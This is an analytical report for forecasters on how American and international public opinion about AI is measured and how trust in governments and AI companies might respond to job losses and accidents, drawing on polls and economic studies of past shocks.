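Concern about AI is high almost however the question is worded. In the AP-NORC poll, which has a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, little changed from March. Concern about jobs is less widespread but growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports from Gallup data that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. A modeller can use concern to judge how people will interpret an event, since a public that already fears AI agents will probably not treat a rogue one as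 a freak accident.

Support for regulation indicates which way the public would push a politician. In October, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar figure from a different kind of sample, a randomly recruited panel. Of 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

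Support this high can't rise much further, so any change in the political response during a takeoff will probably come from salience.

### Salience

Gallup has the longest record of how much people care. Its interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sort the answers into categories. Gallup (2026) put the question to 1,200 adults by telephone in July. AI has no separate category, and the nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology". In the monthly table of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, that category was at 1% in April, August and September 2026 and below 0.5% in the other months since January. The small rise in August may be mostly due to rounding, because a change from 0.4% to 0.6% would look the same in the table.

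The category may miss some of the concern. Gallup could count the answer "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, but unemployment accounted for only 1% of answers in September. Even if all of those answers were about AI, the total would be far below the 20% that *AI 2027* gives for October 2027.

Gallup's table also shows how fast an issue can rise. Immigration went from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February. That month, Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2026) reported very high public awareness of the deployment of immigration agents to Minneapolis and the fatal shootings that followed. Immigration fell to 14% in March and 11% in April, so the jump had a half-life of about a month. War in the Middle East went from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April. Economic problems, taken together, rose from 16% in July 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

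By these standards, a jump from 1% to 20% after a single leaked memo would be exceptional. It would be more plausible if salience had already been building for a year, or if the memo leaked during an economic crisis that people blamed on AI.

Navigator's measure has moved much more than Gallup's. Navigator asks voters to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share including AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Inflation and the cost of living got 61%. Navigator's voters see AI on a list and can pick it as a lesser concern, while Gallup's respondents have to think of it themselves. For a modeller, Navigator's list is the better early indicator, and Gallup's question is the better test of whether AI has begun to dominate politics.

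A ranking of fears measures something different from salience. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change. Ranking above climate change doesn't show that AI is highly salient, because only 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment in September, the same share that named technology.

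| Quantity | Recent American figure | What a model needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable (Navigator Research, October 2026) | Adoption, and the cost to users of restrictions |
| Trust in company leaders | 24% a lot or some (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | Whether people accept companies' assurances |
| Trust in government on AI | 39% trust neither party (Labow, September) | Whether people accept official decisions |
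| Concern | 64% say AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September) | How people interpret new events |
| Support for regulation | 66% want more (Navigator Research, October) | The direction of public pressure |
| Salience | 1% name technology as the top problem (Gallup, September) | The strength of public pressure |

If a model is meant to predict what governments do and can include only two of these measures, it should use salience and support for regulation. If the scenario depends on whether people believe a company or an official body, the model also needs to include trust in that particular institution.

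### A ten-point rise in one month

A modeller can easily mistake noise in polls for a change in opinion, as recent figures on AI's favourability show. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) put AI's favourable share at 49% and its net favourability at +8 in December 2025. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a net favourability of −9 for September 2026. In October it was +1. Navigator ran all three surveys, so they form a single series, and someone fitting a model to the last two points would conclude that trust can recover by ten points in a month.

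Each Navigator wave has about 1,000 registered voters, and Navigator gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for a sample of that size. That margin applies to a single percentage. A ten-point change in a net score is less decisive than it suggests, because the margin for such a change is larger. A net score is the difference between two percentages that tend to move in opposite directions, and a change in it compares two separate samples.

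If *p* is the favourable share, *q* the unfavourable share and *n* the sample size, the variance of the net score is

(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*.

For September, *p* is 0.42 and *q* is 0.51, so the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 3.04 points. For October it is 3.02. The standard error of the change is the square root of 3.04² + 3.02², or 4.3 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 8.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the change is about 2 to 18 points.

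That calculation assumes a simple random sample, which Navigator doesn't have. Pollsters weight respondents to match the population, which adds noise. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for its panel, meaning its estimates have 1.67 times the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. If Navigator's design effect is similar, the margin grows to 10.8 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 21. Any design effect above roughly 1.4 would make the interval include zero. The four published percentages are also rounded, which could put the calculated change off by up to two points.

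The 17-point fall from December to September is better established, because it is well outside even the wider margin. The seven-point difference between December and October is inside both margins. A modeller may therefore infer that AI became less popular during 2026 and probably recovered somewhat in the autumn, but not that it recovered by ten points or that it ended the period less popular than it began.

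One way to estimate the size of the recovery is to consider how much opinion normally moves. If true net favourability typically changes by about three points a month, a noisy ten-point rise in the polls implies a real change of only about two points. If it typically changes by five or six points, the best estimate is about five. Using the full ten points would make public opinion in the scenario far too volatile.

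Navigator Research discusses the rise in the context of an AI summit that President Trump had held with technology companies some weeks earlier. Republicans' net favourability rose by 16 points, which fits the idea that they were following their party's leader. Yet 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the executive order that Trump signed. The change among older men was even larger, at 22 points, but an analyst who compares enough small groups is likely to find a large change in one of them by chance. A sample of 1,000 can't include many older men, and if each wave had 200, the margin of error on their change would be about 19 points before allowing for weighting.

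Support for regulation moved less, but the evidence of a change is firmer. It rose from 60% in December to 66% in October, more than the margin of error on the change, which is 4.2 points, or 5.5 with Annenberg's design effect. The increase in the share of voters who put AI among their top five issues, from 7% to 21%, is clearer still. A model with a single trust variable could not reproduce these results, because over the same ten months people came to want more regulation and to care more about AI, while their opinion of the technology may have ended up where it started.

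Interviewing the same people twice reduces the noise in estimates of change. Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 people after about four months. The share who thought government had done too little rose by 2.5 points between the two full samples (interval −2.1 to +7.2) and by 3.4 points when measured within individuals (−0.3 to +7.1). Expectations that AI would harm the country didn't change detectably on either measure. Individual answers were much less steady than the totals. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people seem not to have firm views on AI, so a real event could change them.

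### Other countries

American figures don't transfer well to other countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last with 31%, behind Japan with 32% and Hungary with 33%. Britain was at 39%, Germany at 49% and India at 65%. Singapore came first with 81%, followed by Indonesia with 76%.

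The same accident could therefore have different political effects in different places. People in Singapore might believe their government when it says it has fixed the problem, while Americans might not believe theirs. But people who distrust their government can still want more rules. Americans trust their government less than people in any other country surveyed, yet they want more regulation of AI, whether by the government or someone else.

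The ranking is more reliable than the levels. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center also asked Americans whether they trusted their government on AI, but its question was about regulating "effectively" instead of "responsibly". Pew found that 44% trusted it and 47% distrusted it, so two reputable pollsters got results 13 points apart on nearly the same subject at about the same time. A modeller who needs a starting level for the United States should use the whole range from 31% to 44%.

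The Ipsos ranking doesn't include China, so it has no comparable figure for one of the two most important governments in a scenario about rivalry between the United States and China. Pew asked people in 25 countries about foreign regulators, and a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Those figures may help estimate how people in other countries would receive a treaty written by the two powers, but they don't measure public opinion within China.

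Survey methods vary between countries too. Stanford HAI warns that another of its sources, an online survey about AI at work in 47 countries, reached a disproportionately urban and educated group in Nigeria. Some of the apparent enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries may come from surveying the people who are easiest to reach online.

### Trust in institutions and acceptance of AI

Trust in institutions and trust in AI can rise and fall together, but they can also move in opposite directions. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes two routes to a favourable view of AI. In the "stewardship pathway", people accept AI because they trust institutions to govern it responsibly. In the "substitution pathway", people welcome AI because they distrust the humans who currently do the job. Someone who thinks the local courts are corrupt might prefer a machine judge for that reason.

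The high trust and high optimism of Southeast Asian countries in the Ipsos data look like stewardship. The direct evidence for substitution is narrower. Flanders and Nungsari cite an earlier study of content moderation (deciding which online posts to remove) in which distrust of humans increased trust in AI under some conditions.

Flanders and Nungsari's data come from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who gave a definite answer, 57% said good. The best predictor of that answer was general optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in every country. Trust in institutions predicted it in some groups but not in others. When they sorted respondents into eleven groups by their broader values, the share who said good ranged only from 49% to 62%, so most of the disagreement about AI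 was within groups.

The survey can't show which pathway anyone followed, because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution. The data are also provisional, and the interviews began in 2024 and 2025. Still, the finding rules out the common shortcut of tying trust in AI to trust in government with a fixed positive link. If a scandal discredits a government during a takeoff, some citizens will stop believing its assurances about AI safety, and others will decide that an AI would govern at least as well. Overall trust in AI might barely change while the two groups move apart, and a company whose product gives policy advice could benefit from the scandal.

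### Wording and sponsors

Pollsters can get very different answers by changing what they set against regulation. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict rules for 33%, a much closer result than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9%. A survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also covers, offered a choice between advancing "science, medicine, and other fields" through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. Across the countries surveyed, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely American voters, simply asked whether people prioritised safety or innovation, and 76%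 chose safety while 12% chose innovation.

These differences are useful in a scenario, though they make it hard to give a single level of support. Politicians and companies will make the argument about China during a takeoff, and Napolitan's figures suggest how much support for regulation might remain when they do. A modeller could start with support at 66% and let it fall towards 43% when the race with China dominates the debate. The size of that fall is a guess, since the two questions differ in other ways and 23% of Napolitan's respondents weren't sure.

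How a poll treats unsure people can change its result almost as much. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third chose "not sure". Hardly anyone in Annenberg's survey was unsure, and 68% said the government had done too little. Some of the gap probably comes from people who have no firm opinion but will give one if they aren't offered a "not sure" option.

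When a poll's sponsor has an interest in the answer, it is worth looking for a second source. Google, for example, sells AI. Pollsters from two firms lead Navigator, advised by a committee of progressive strategists and campaigners, and they publish guidance on political messages. Navigator's 66% for more regulation is reassuringly close to the 68% in Annenberg's academic survey. *Trump and AI* names no sponsor, and it asked about safety straight after two questions about Donald Trump's performance. That order might have pushed the president's opponents towards safety, but 73% of Republicans chose it too, so the effect can't have been large.

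Summaries also need checking against the full report. The opening bullet points of Navigator's September report state that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day, but the report's figures show that 55% use it at least once a week. The AI Index's list of highlights states that experts expect AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, but the chapter itself gives 18%.

### Joining different series

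The worst errors come from plotting different pollsters' results as a single trend. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found about 70% opposition to local data centres in May 2026, Annenberg found 61% in June and July, and Navigator found 58% in September. Together these figures look like a steady decline, but Annenberg and Navigator each recorded steep rises in their own series. A single pollster can also change the population it surveys. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026), published in August, uses a July poll of battleground congressional districts, so its results don't belong in the same series as Navigator's national ones.

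A modeller can combine series by giving each its own baseline. Let *T* be the underlying level of trust at a given time. A poll result *y* from a particular pollster and question is then

*y* = *a* + *bT* + *e*,

where *a* is that question's usual tendency to come out high or low, *b* is how strongly its answers respond to a real change, and *e* is sampling error. Each question keeps its own *a* and *b*, so a new pollster with a harsher wording doesn't look like a collapse in trust. Estimating them requires several waves of the same question, and for most AI questions there are only two or three. Until there are more, it is safer to keep one good series per quantity and use the others to check its direction.

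### Answers written by AI

AI can also corrupt the poll data. Many of these polls use opt-in online panels, whose members volunteer and often earn small rewards. Narrative Strategies (2026) notes that a conventional margin of error doesn't strictly apply to samples from such panels. It also describes typical safeguards from a June survey of 1,033 registered voters: steps to prevent duplicate responses, questions that catch inattentive people, and the removal of anyone who finishes much too fast. These checks work against careless humans, but a language model can read every question carefully, pass an attention test and wait a plausible time before answering.

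A small share of fake respondents could distort a poll if they all leaned the same way. If about 9% of respondents were machines that always answered favourably, Navigator's net favourability would move from −9 to +1 with no change in real opinion. If 6% were machines that always picked AI, the share naming it as a top-five priority would rise from 16% to 21%. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026. But answers from a few popular models could share the same bias, in which case their errors would not cancel out and a larger sample would not help.

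Telephone polls such as Gallup's and panels that recruit at random, such as those of AP-NORC and Annenberg, are harder to infiltrate because people can't sign themselves up. But a genuine member of an online panel can still paste the questions into a chatbot. Forecasters should give these surveys more weight as AI improves. A growing gap between them and the opt-in panels would be a warning sign.

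Some companies now sell artificial respondents openly. YouGov advertises a product in which "AI twins" answer a client's questions instantly and live panellists check the results within 30 minutes. This may be useful for testing an advertisement, but it is a doubtful way to measure a trust shock, because a model built on people's past answers may not predict how they will react to something that has never happened.

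This problem would get worse in a takeoff, just as the polls became most important. Politicians respond to published polls whether or not they are accurate, so a scenario set in the later stages may need separate variables for what people think and what the polls show. For example, the public could be furious at an AI company accused of hiding a dangerous model while the polls looked reassuring, and Congress might not discover the difference until the next election.

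## Estimating how job loss changes trust

Economists have measured how people voted after their regions lost jobs to Chinese imports, industrial robots and the 2008 financial crisis. For the financial crisis, they also measured which institutions people still trusted. AI caused none of these shocks, so a forecaster has to judge how much of the evidence applies to a takeoff.

Four steps lead from AI to a political reaction. First, people lose jobs. Second, they attribute the losses to AI or to something else. Third, they blame an institution, such as an AI company, their employer or the government. Finally, they trust that institution less, vote differently or give up on politics.

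A model that goes straight from job losses to political change will get the size of the effect wrong, because it skips steps that each reduce the number of people affected. Suppose unemployment rises by four points, half the public attributes the rise to AI, and 40% of that half blames AI companies. Then only a fifth of the public has a new reason to distrust the companies. A forecaster who borrowed an estimate from a crisis in which everyone blamed the same culprit would overstate the damage fivefold. Such a model can also assign the distrust to the wrong institution. If most people blame the president, the companies may keep the public's trust while the government loses the trust it needs to regulate them.

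### Job losses so far

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, finds almost no sign in American jobs figures that AI is putting people out of work. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general and now have slightly higher unemployment, but this reversal happened in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. The surge in the number of graduates after 2010 is a more likely cause than AI.

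Unemployment forecasts differ widely. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a rate of around 5%, and 6% in 2030 if AI advances rapidly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted 10–20% within five years. The figure a scenario's author chooses determines much of the effect that job loss can have on trust.

The unemployment rate could also miss many of the losses, because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who never finds a first job and stops looking is not officially unemployed. In the economists' rapid scenario, labour force participation falls more than unemployment rises, and their forecasts of participation in 2050 range from roughly 45% to 65%. The historical estimates of lost trust use the unemployment rate, so a forecaster whose scenario has people leaving the labour force should convert those departures into an equivalent rise in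 unemployment.

Far more workers fear losing their job to technology than have lost one to it. Saad reports that a record 27% of American workers fear technology will make their job obsolete, although few of them can have seen this happen to anyone they know.

### Attributing the losses to AI

People may blame AI for more job losses than it causes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) reports that 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, while only 52% were concerned about a job loss in the family for any reason. Job losses to AI are a subset of all job losses, so the first figure should be lower. Mentioning AI apparently made the prospect more frightening, and some people will probably attribute an ordinary layoff to AI if a politician or a newspaper suggests it.

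Weinberg's *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* describes a precedent, the automation scare of the early 1960s. Unemployment was high after a recession, many Americans suspected machines were the cause, and the government set up a presidential commission. The fear faded when unemployment fell. Whether people blamed technology had depended at least as much on the state of the economy as on what the machines were doing.

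People can also misattribute job losses when AI is the cause. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* divides the public by what people think AI does to the economy: 37.5% think it replaces workers' skills, lowers pay and benefits only firms; 33.5% think it complements workers' skills; 12% doubt it will have much effect; and 17% are highly uncertain. After AI causes layoffs, people outside the first group may blame something else. People who think AI replaces workers also favour restricting immigration, perhaps because they see immigrants as rivals for the remaining jobs. So even people who correctly blame AI for job losses can direct their anger at immigrants, who did not cause them.

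### Whom people blamed after 2008

The best evidence on trust comes from Europe's financial crisis. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, but Germany soon recovered, while average unemployment across Spain's regions rose from 8% to 26%. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) matched regional unemployment to the European Social Survey, which interviews about 2,000 people per country every two years. Its main analysis of trust covers 184 regions in 24 countries.

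They first compared each region with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between regions, such as a long history of corruption. But falling trust might harm a local economy, or some third event might damage both. They therefore also used each region's dependence on construction, which collapsed almost everywhere, to predict how many jobs the region would lose, and looked only at the part of unemployment that this predicted. If construction affects trust only through jobs, the result is a causal effect.

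The table shows their estimates converted to a trust scale from 0 to 100. Both columns use the construction method. The left column follows regions through all the surveys, and the right column compares 2014 with 2008.

| Institution | Points of trust lost per point of unemployment, all surveys | Same, 2008 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| National parliament | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Politicians | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| European Parliament | 0.8 | 1.7 |
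| Legal system | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| United Nations | 0.2, not distinguishable from zero | 1.2 |
| Police | 0.2, not distinguishable from zero | 0.6, not distinguishable from zero |

Unemployment reduced trust most in the institutions that people could hold responsible for the economy. VoxEU reasonably concludes that Europeans blamed the national and European political establishments. Unemployment barely reduced trust in the police, who had no part in the crisis. But trust in the United Nations did fall in the comparison of 2014 with 2008, so some of the distrust may have spread to institutions with no plausible responsibility.

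Simpler methods that don't use construction give smaller estimates, from 0.3 to 0.9 points of trust in national parliaments. The lowest comes from comparing regions only with others in the same part of Europe. The construction estimates may be too high because regions that had built heavily also suffered the worst of the property crash, and people there could have lost trust in politicians because of falling house prices or problems at their bank.

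Britain's vote to leave the European Union gives a reason to suspect this. Applying the construction method to the referendum, Algan and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in unemployment added 12 to 17 points to the Leave vote. Unemployment in the average British district had risen by two points, so the rise would account for 24 to 34 points of Leave's 52%, which is hard to believe. Districts with many builders presumably differed from the others in ways that had little to do with the recession.

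The change in unemployment mattered more for voting than its level. Algan and colleagues connect this with research on happiness, which finds that people react strongly to a loss and then adjust. A forecaster should therefore apply these estimates to recent rises in unemployment, not to its level. If AI removes the same number of jobs over ten years instead of two, trust will probably fall less at any one time. Weinberg similarly argues that American strikes over automation have happened in one industry after another, too far apart to become a movement.

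### Effects on voting

Unemployment affected voting more than it affected trust. Using the construction method, Algan and colleagues find that a one-point rise in unemployment added 2 to 4.4 points to the vote for anti-establishment parties across all elections, and 1.3 to 2.4 points in a comparison of averages before and after the crisis. These parties were on the far right, the radical left or neither, and unemployment did not consistently move people to the left or the right. It had no significant effect on turnout.

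*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied American regions whose industries competed with Chinese imports. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. The study measured each area's exposure by its initial mix of industries, and isolated the import growth that came from China's greater capacity to export. Exposed districts became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016, and conservatives gained at the expense of moderates. But the effect on the Republicans' share of the congressional vote was small and in some years negative. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few could change the winner, while Democrats gained them in safe ones.

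Autor and colleagues, who call their evidence "strong though not definitive", found that the same rise in imports had opposite political effects in different places, which makes the direction of a backlash hard to predict. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Imports surged soon after 2001, but the political shift took years to appear.

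Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. These parties are much better known for opposing immigration than for opposing robots. Voters can punish the establishment for automation without anyone proposing to regulate robots, so a model should not count every protest vote as pressure on AI companies.

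In the United States, a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, according to estimates in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. The essay predicts a serious populist backlash once unemployment has risen by at least two points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame, though it describes the two-point threshold as arbitrary. Two points of the vote would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential result, which gives politicians a reason to take notice, but nothing in the European data suggests that public feeling changes suddenly when unemployment has risen by two points. The requirement for a clear story has better support because it is the same as the attribution step.

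### Survey experiments

Experiments can isolate the effect of beliefs about AI from everything else that happens in a recession. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, ran three for a 2019 paper. Telling American workers about automation convinced them that it threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a later experiment that tested the effect of urgency. Anil Menon and Zhang assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a forecast that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Nearer dates generally caused no more concern than distant ones. ScienceBlog's *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall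 on Deaf Ears* dates the fieldwork to March 2024, when a warning about 2026 may have sounded far-fetched.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found larger shifts in opinion in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, so raising the subject affected support for specific policies more than the content of the argument did.

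Battiston and colleagues also offered people the chance to sign a real petition. About 43% said they would, but around 3% did, so polls about what people would do if AI took their jobs may overstate how many would act. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign by about three points, and no statement led to a surge of activism.

The type of threat also matters. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. Support rose for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. They also cite work by Borwein and others, who found that, unlike offshoring, automation and AI do not increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers. People may find it easier to resent a foreign factory than software they also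 use.

Unlike these experiments, *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) measured trust, with about 1,200 people in Britain and a similar number in the United States. Those who read that AI replaces jobs reported more erosion of trust in democracy, and less willingness to take part politically in decisions about AI, than those who read that AI creates jobs. In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who saw AI as replacing jobs also tended to be more dissatisfied with democracy.

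This experiment is the best evidence that fear alone can damage trust before anyone is laid off. But the comparison group read good news about AI, so the measured effect combines the harm from a gloomy message with the benefit of a cheerful one. The experiment also measured trust in democracy, not in AI companies. Forecasters can use it to predict the direction of the effect, but not how much trust would fall in a country where people are reading the usual headlines.

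### Why the experiments find less

Studies of real regions find large effects and experiments find small ones because the two kinds of study measure different things. Reading a few paragraphs is a much weaker experience than living for two years in a town where employers are closing. Many respondents had also already heard the message. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they would have learned little from a pessimistic statement.

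Real job losses also affect people who keep their jobs. If a one-point rise in unemployment shifts the vote by two or more points, it must be changing the minds of people who are still employed. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg in which voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. Algan and colleagues found that trust fell more among older Europeans, although unemployment had hit younger ones harder. Politicians and news organisations then take up the grievance and tell people whom to blame. An experiment that interviews strangers one at a time doesn't capture these effects.

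The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang asked about policies, which people may judge by long-standing political loyalties, while the regional studies counted votes and measured trust. The regional effects on trust are not very large. A five-percentage-point rise in unemployment, as in a severe recession, lowers trust in parliament by 1.5 to 11 points out of 100. Battiston and colleagues produced effects of roughly the same size with a page of text, though on a different question and with no evidence that the effects lasted.

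A forecaster should therefore take the size of the response from the regional studies and use the experiments to think about attribution. The null results suggest that a model shouldn't assume the public reacts to forecasts of job loss as it would to actual job loss.

### A range for the model

Algan and colleagues give eight main estimates for national parliaments, from 0.3 to 2.1 points of trust per point of unemployment, with a median of about 0.8. That is a reasonable range for trust in a national government. For another institution, the forecaster needs to adjust for blame, and for anything that softens the blow:

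trust lost = *c* × *s* × *u* × (1 − *r*).

*u* is the recent rise in unemployment in percentage points, and *c* is the response of 0.3 to 2.1. The share *s* is the blame that falls on the institution divided by the blame that fell on European parliaments after 2008, so it is 1 for a national government in a similar crisis. The offset *r* is the fraction of the damage prevented by benefits, retraining or cheap AI services.

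For AI companies, *s* is a guess. Blue Rose Research found that 55% of Americans thought tech companies should be financially responsible for American jobs that AI eliminates, so the companies will get some of the blame. But after 2008 voters directed their anger at politicians, and many will do so again. A value of 0.5 seems sensible. It could be as low as 0.1 if people mostly blame tariffs or immigrants, or as high as 1.5 if companies boast about the workers they have replaced. An independent testing body might do as well as Europe's police did, as long as people don't see it as part of the industry.

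| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in national government lost per point of unemployment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | Algan and colleagues, Europe after 2008 |
| Trust in AI companies lost per point of unemployment | 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | Guess: the row above, adjusted for blame |
| Trust in independent testers lost per point of unemployment | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Guess, by analogy with the police |
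| Time until half the effect on trust appears | Immediate | 6 months | 2 years | Guess; the surveys were two years apart |
| Offset, *r* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Guess |

The range for government is based on evidence, but applying it to a takeoff is still a judgement. The whole economy shrank after 2008, whereas in a takeoff unemployment might rise while output booms. Governments would then have more money for compensation, which could weaken the effect of job loss on trust. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* expects voters to be furious at being excluded from a boom, which could strengthen the effect. The only modern American case the paper finds of rising unemployment during a boom, even on a small scale, is the China shock. Nobody has measured whether growth weakens or strengthens the effect.

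The lag is a guess because surveys two years apart can't distinguish an immediate loss of trust from one that takes eighteen months. The loss seems to last, since the estimated effect was no smaller in 2014 than in 2012, although the 2014 comparison covers fewer countries. A half-life of at least two years is therefore a fair guess. People who change their minds can't vote differently until the next election.

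Average trust on a scale is also different from the share of people who trust. Assuming individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a one-point fall in average trust moves about 1.5% of people from above the midpoint to below it. A forecaster who models poll percentages should therefore multiply the estimates by about 1.5.

### What might soften the effect

When Blue Rose Research asked Americans how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI, 54% said it should create well-paid jobs and 17% said it should provide direct income support. Cash may still prevent much hardship, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that replacing 80% of someone's income prevents 80% of the distrust.

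The effect of compensation for job loss on trust could depend as much on who offers it as on the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the public will see such plans as a settlement offer from the party at fault, made before the public has begun to negotiate. If so, benefits that voters win through Congress would restore more trust than the same benefits designed by a company.

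Retraining has a different weakness, which is that it appeals most to the people who are least likely to be angry. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that people who think AI complements workers support programmes that help workers adapt, while those who think it replaces workers prefer to preserve existing jobs and to tax or regulate AI.

Cheap AI services help people who are already comfortable. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to have good jobs already. Free medical or legal advice could reach people without good jobs. Nobody has shown that using such a service makes up for losing a salary, or that gratitude for the service extends to the company that provides it.

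Reassurance is the least expensive option, and it may be able to reverse the psychological damage. *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, from the University of Vienna, reports an experiment on trust in democracy and argues that telling people AI's path is not fixed can counteract the loss. The difficulty is finding a messenger people trust. Only 26% of Americans trust leaders in government and technology who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 67% don't, according to Blue Rose Research. A promise from those leaders might reduce trust further if layoffs followed.

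An offset of 0.2 is a guess that these measures help a little. If unemployment rises from 5% to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, in two years, then with the central values trust in the government eventually falls by about 3 points out of 100 and trust in AI companies by less than 2. With the highest response and no offset, the falls are 11 and 16 points. A rise to 20% unemployment would triple all of these figures. Spain and Greece have had rises that large, but the American evidence on voting covers only much smaller ones.

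The same calculation can check an existing scenario. In *AI 2027*, unemployment rises by one point, which on the central estimate would explain less than half a point of lost trust in OpenBrain. The rest of the company's unpopularity must come from fear of losing a job or from something other than jobs. Fear needs its own term in the model. Since the size of its effect is unknown, the forecaster could run the scenario once with no loss of trust before the layoffs begin and once with an early loss of, say, five points.

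## Estimating how accidents and misuse change trust

An accident happens on a particular day, so a forecaster can compare polls from before and after it, which is harder to do with job losses that build up over months. After the accidents that people still remember, other technologies typically lost between a quarter and a third of their supporters. AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 have had much less effect, as far as polls can detect.

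### Turning an episode into numbers

Four numbers describe a trust shock. The size is the fall in trust between the last poll before the event and the first one after it. The half-life is the time it takes to reverse half of that fall. The spread is the fall in trust in a similar institution divided by the fall in trust in the one responsible. The residue is the part of the fall that is never reversed.

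If trust is *G*₀ points below its old level just after the event, and *G*₁ points below it *t* months later, the half-life is

*t* × ln 2 / ln(*G*₀ / *G*₁).

In late 2017 the American motoring organisation AAA found that 63% of drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. AAA found that the share of fearful drivers was 73% in April 2018 and 71% early in 2019. The increase over the 2017 level shrank from ten points to eight in nine months, which gives a half-life of about 28 months.

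Ordinary sampling error could change that estimate greatly. The true gap in 2019 could have been five points, which would make the half-life nine months, or still ten, which would mean the fear hadn't faded at all. The choice of baseline matters even more. AAA had found 78% afraid in early 2017, so a forecaster who used that poll as the baseline would conclude that a fatal crash had made people less afraid.

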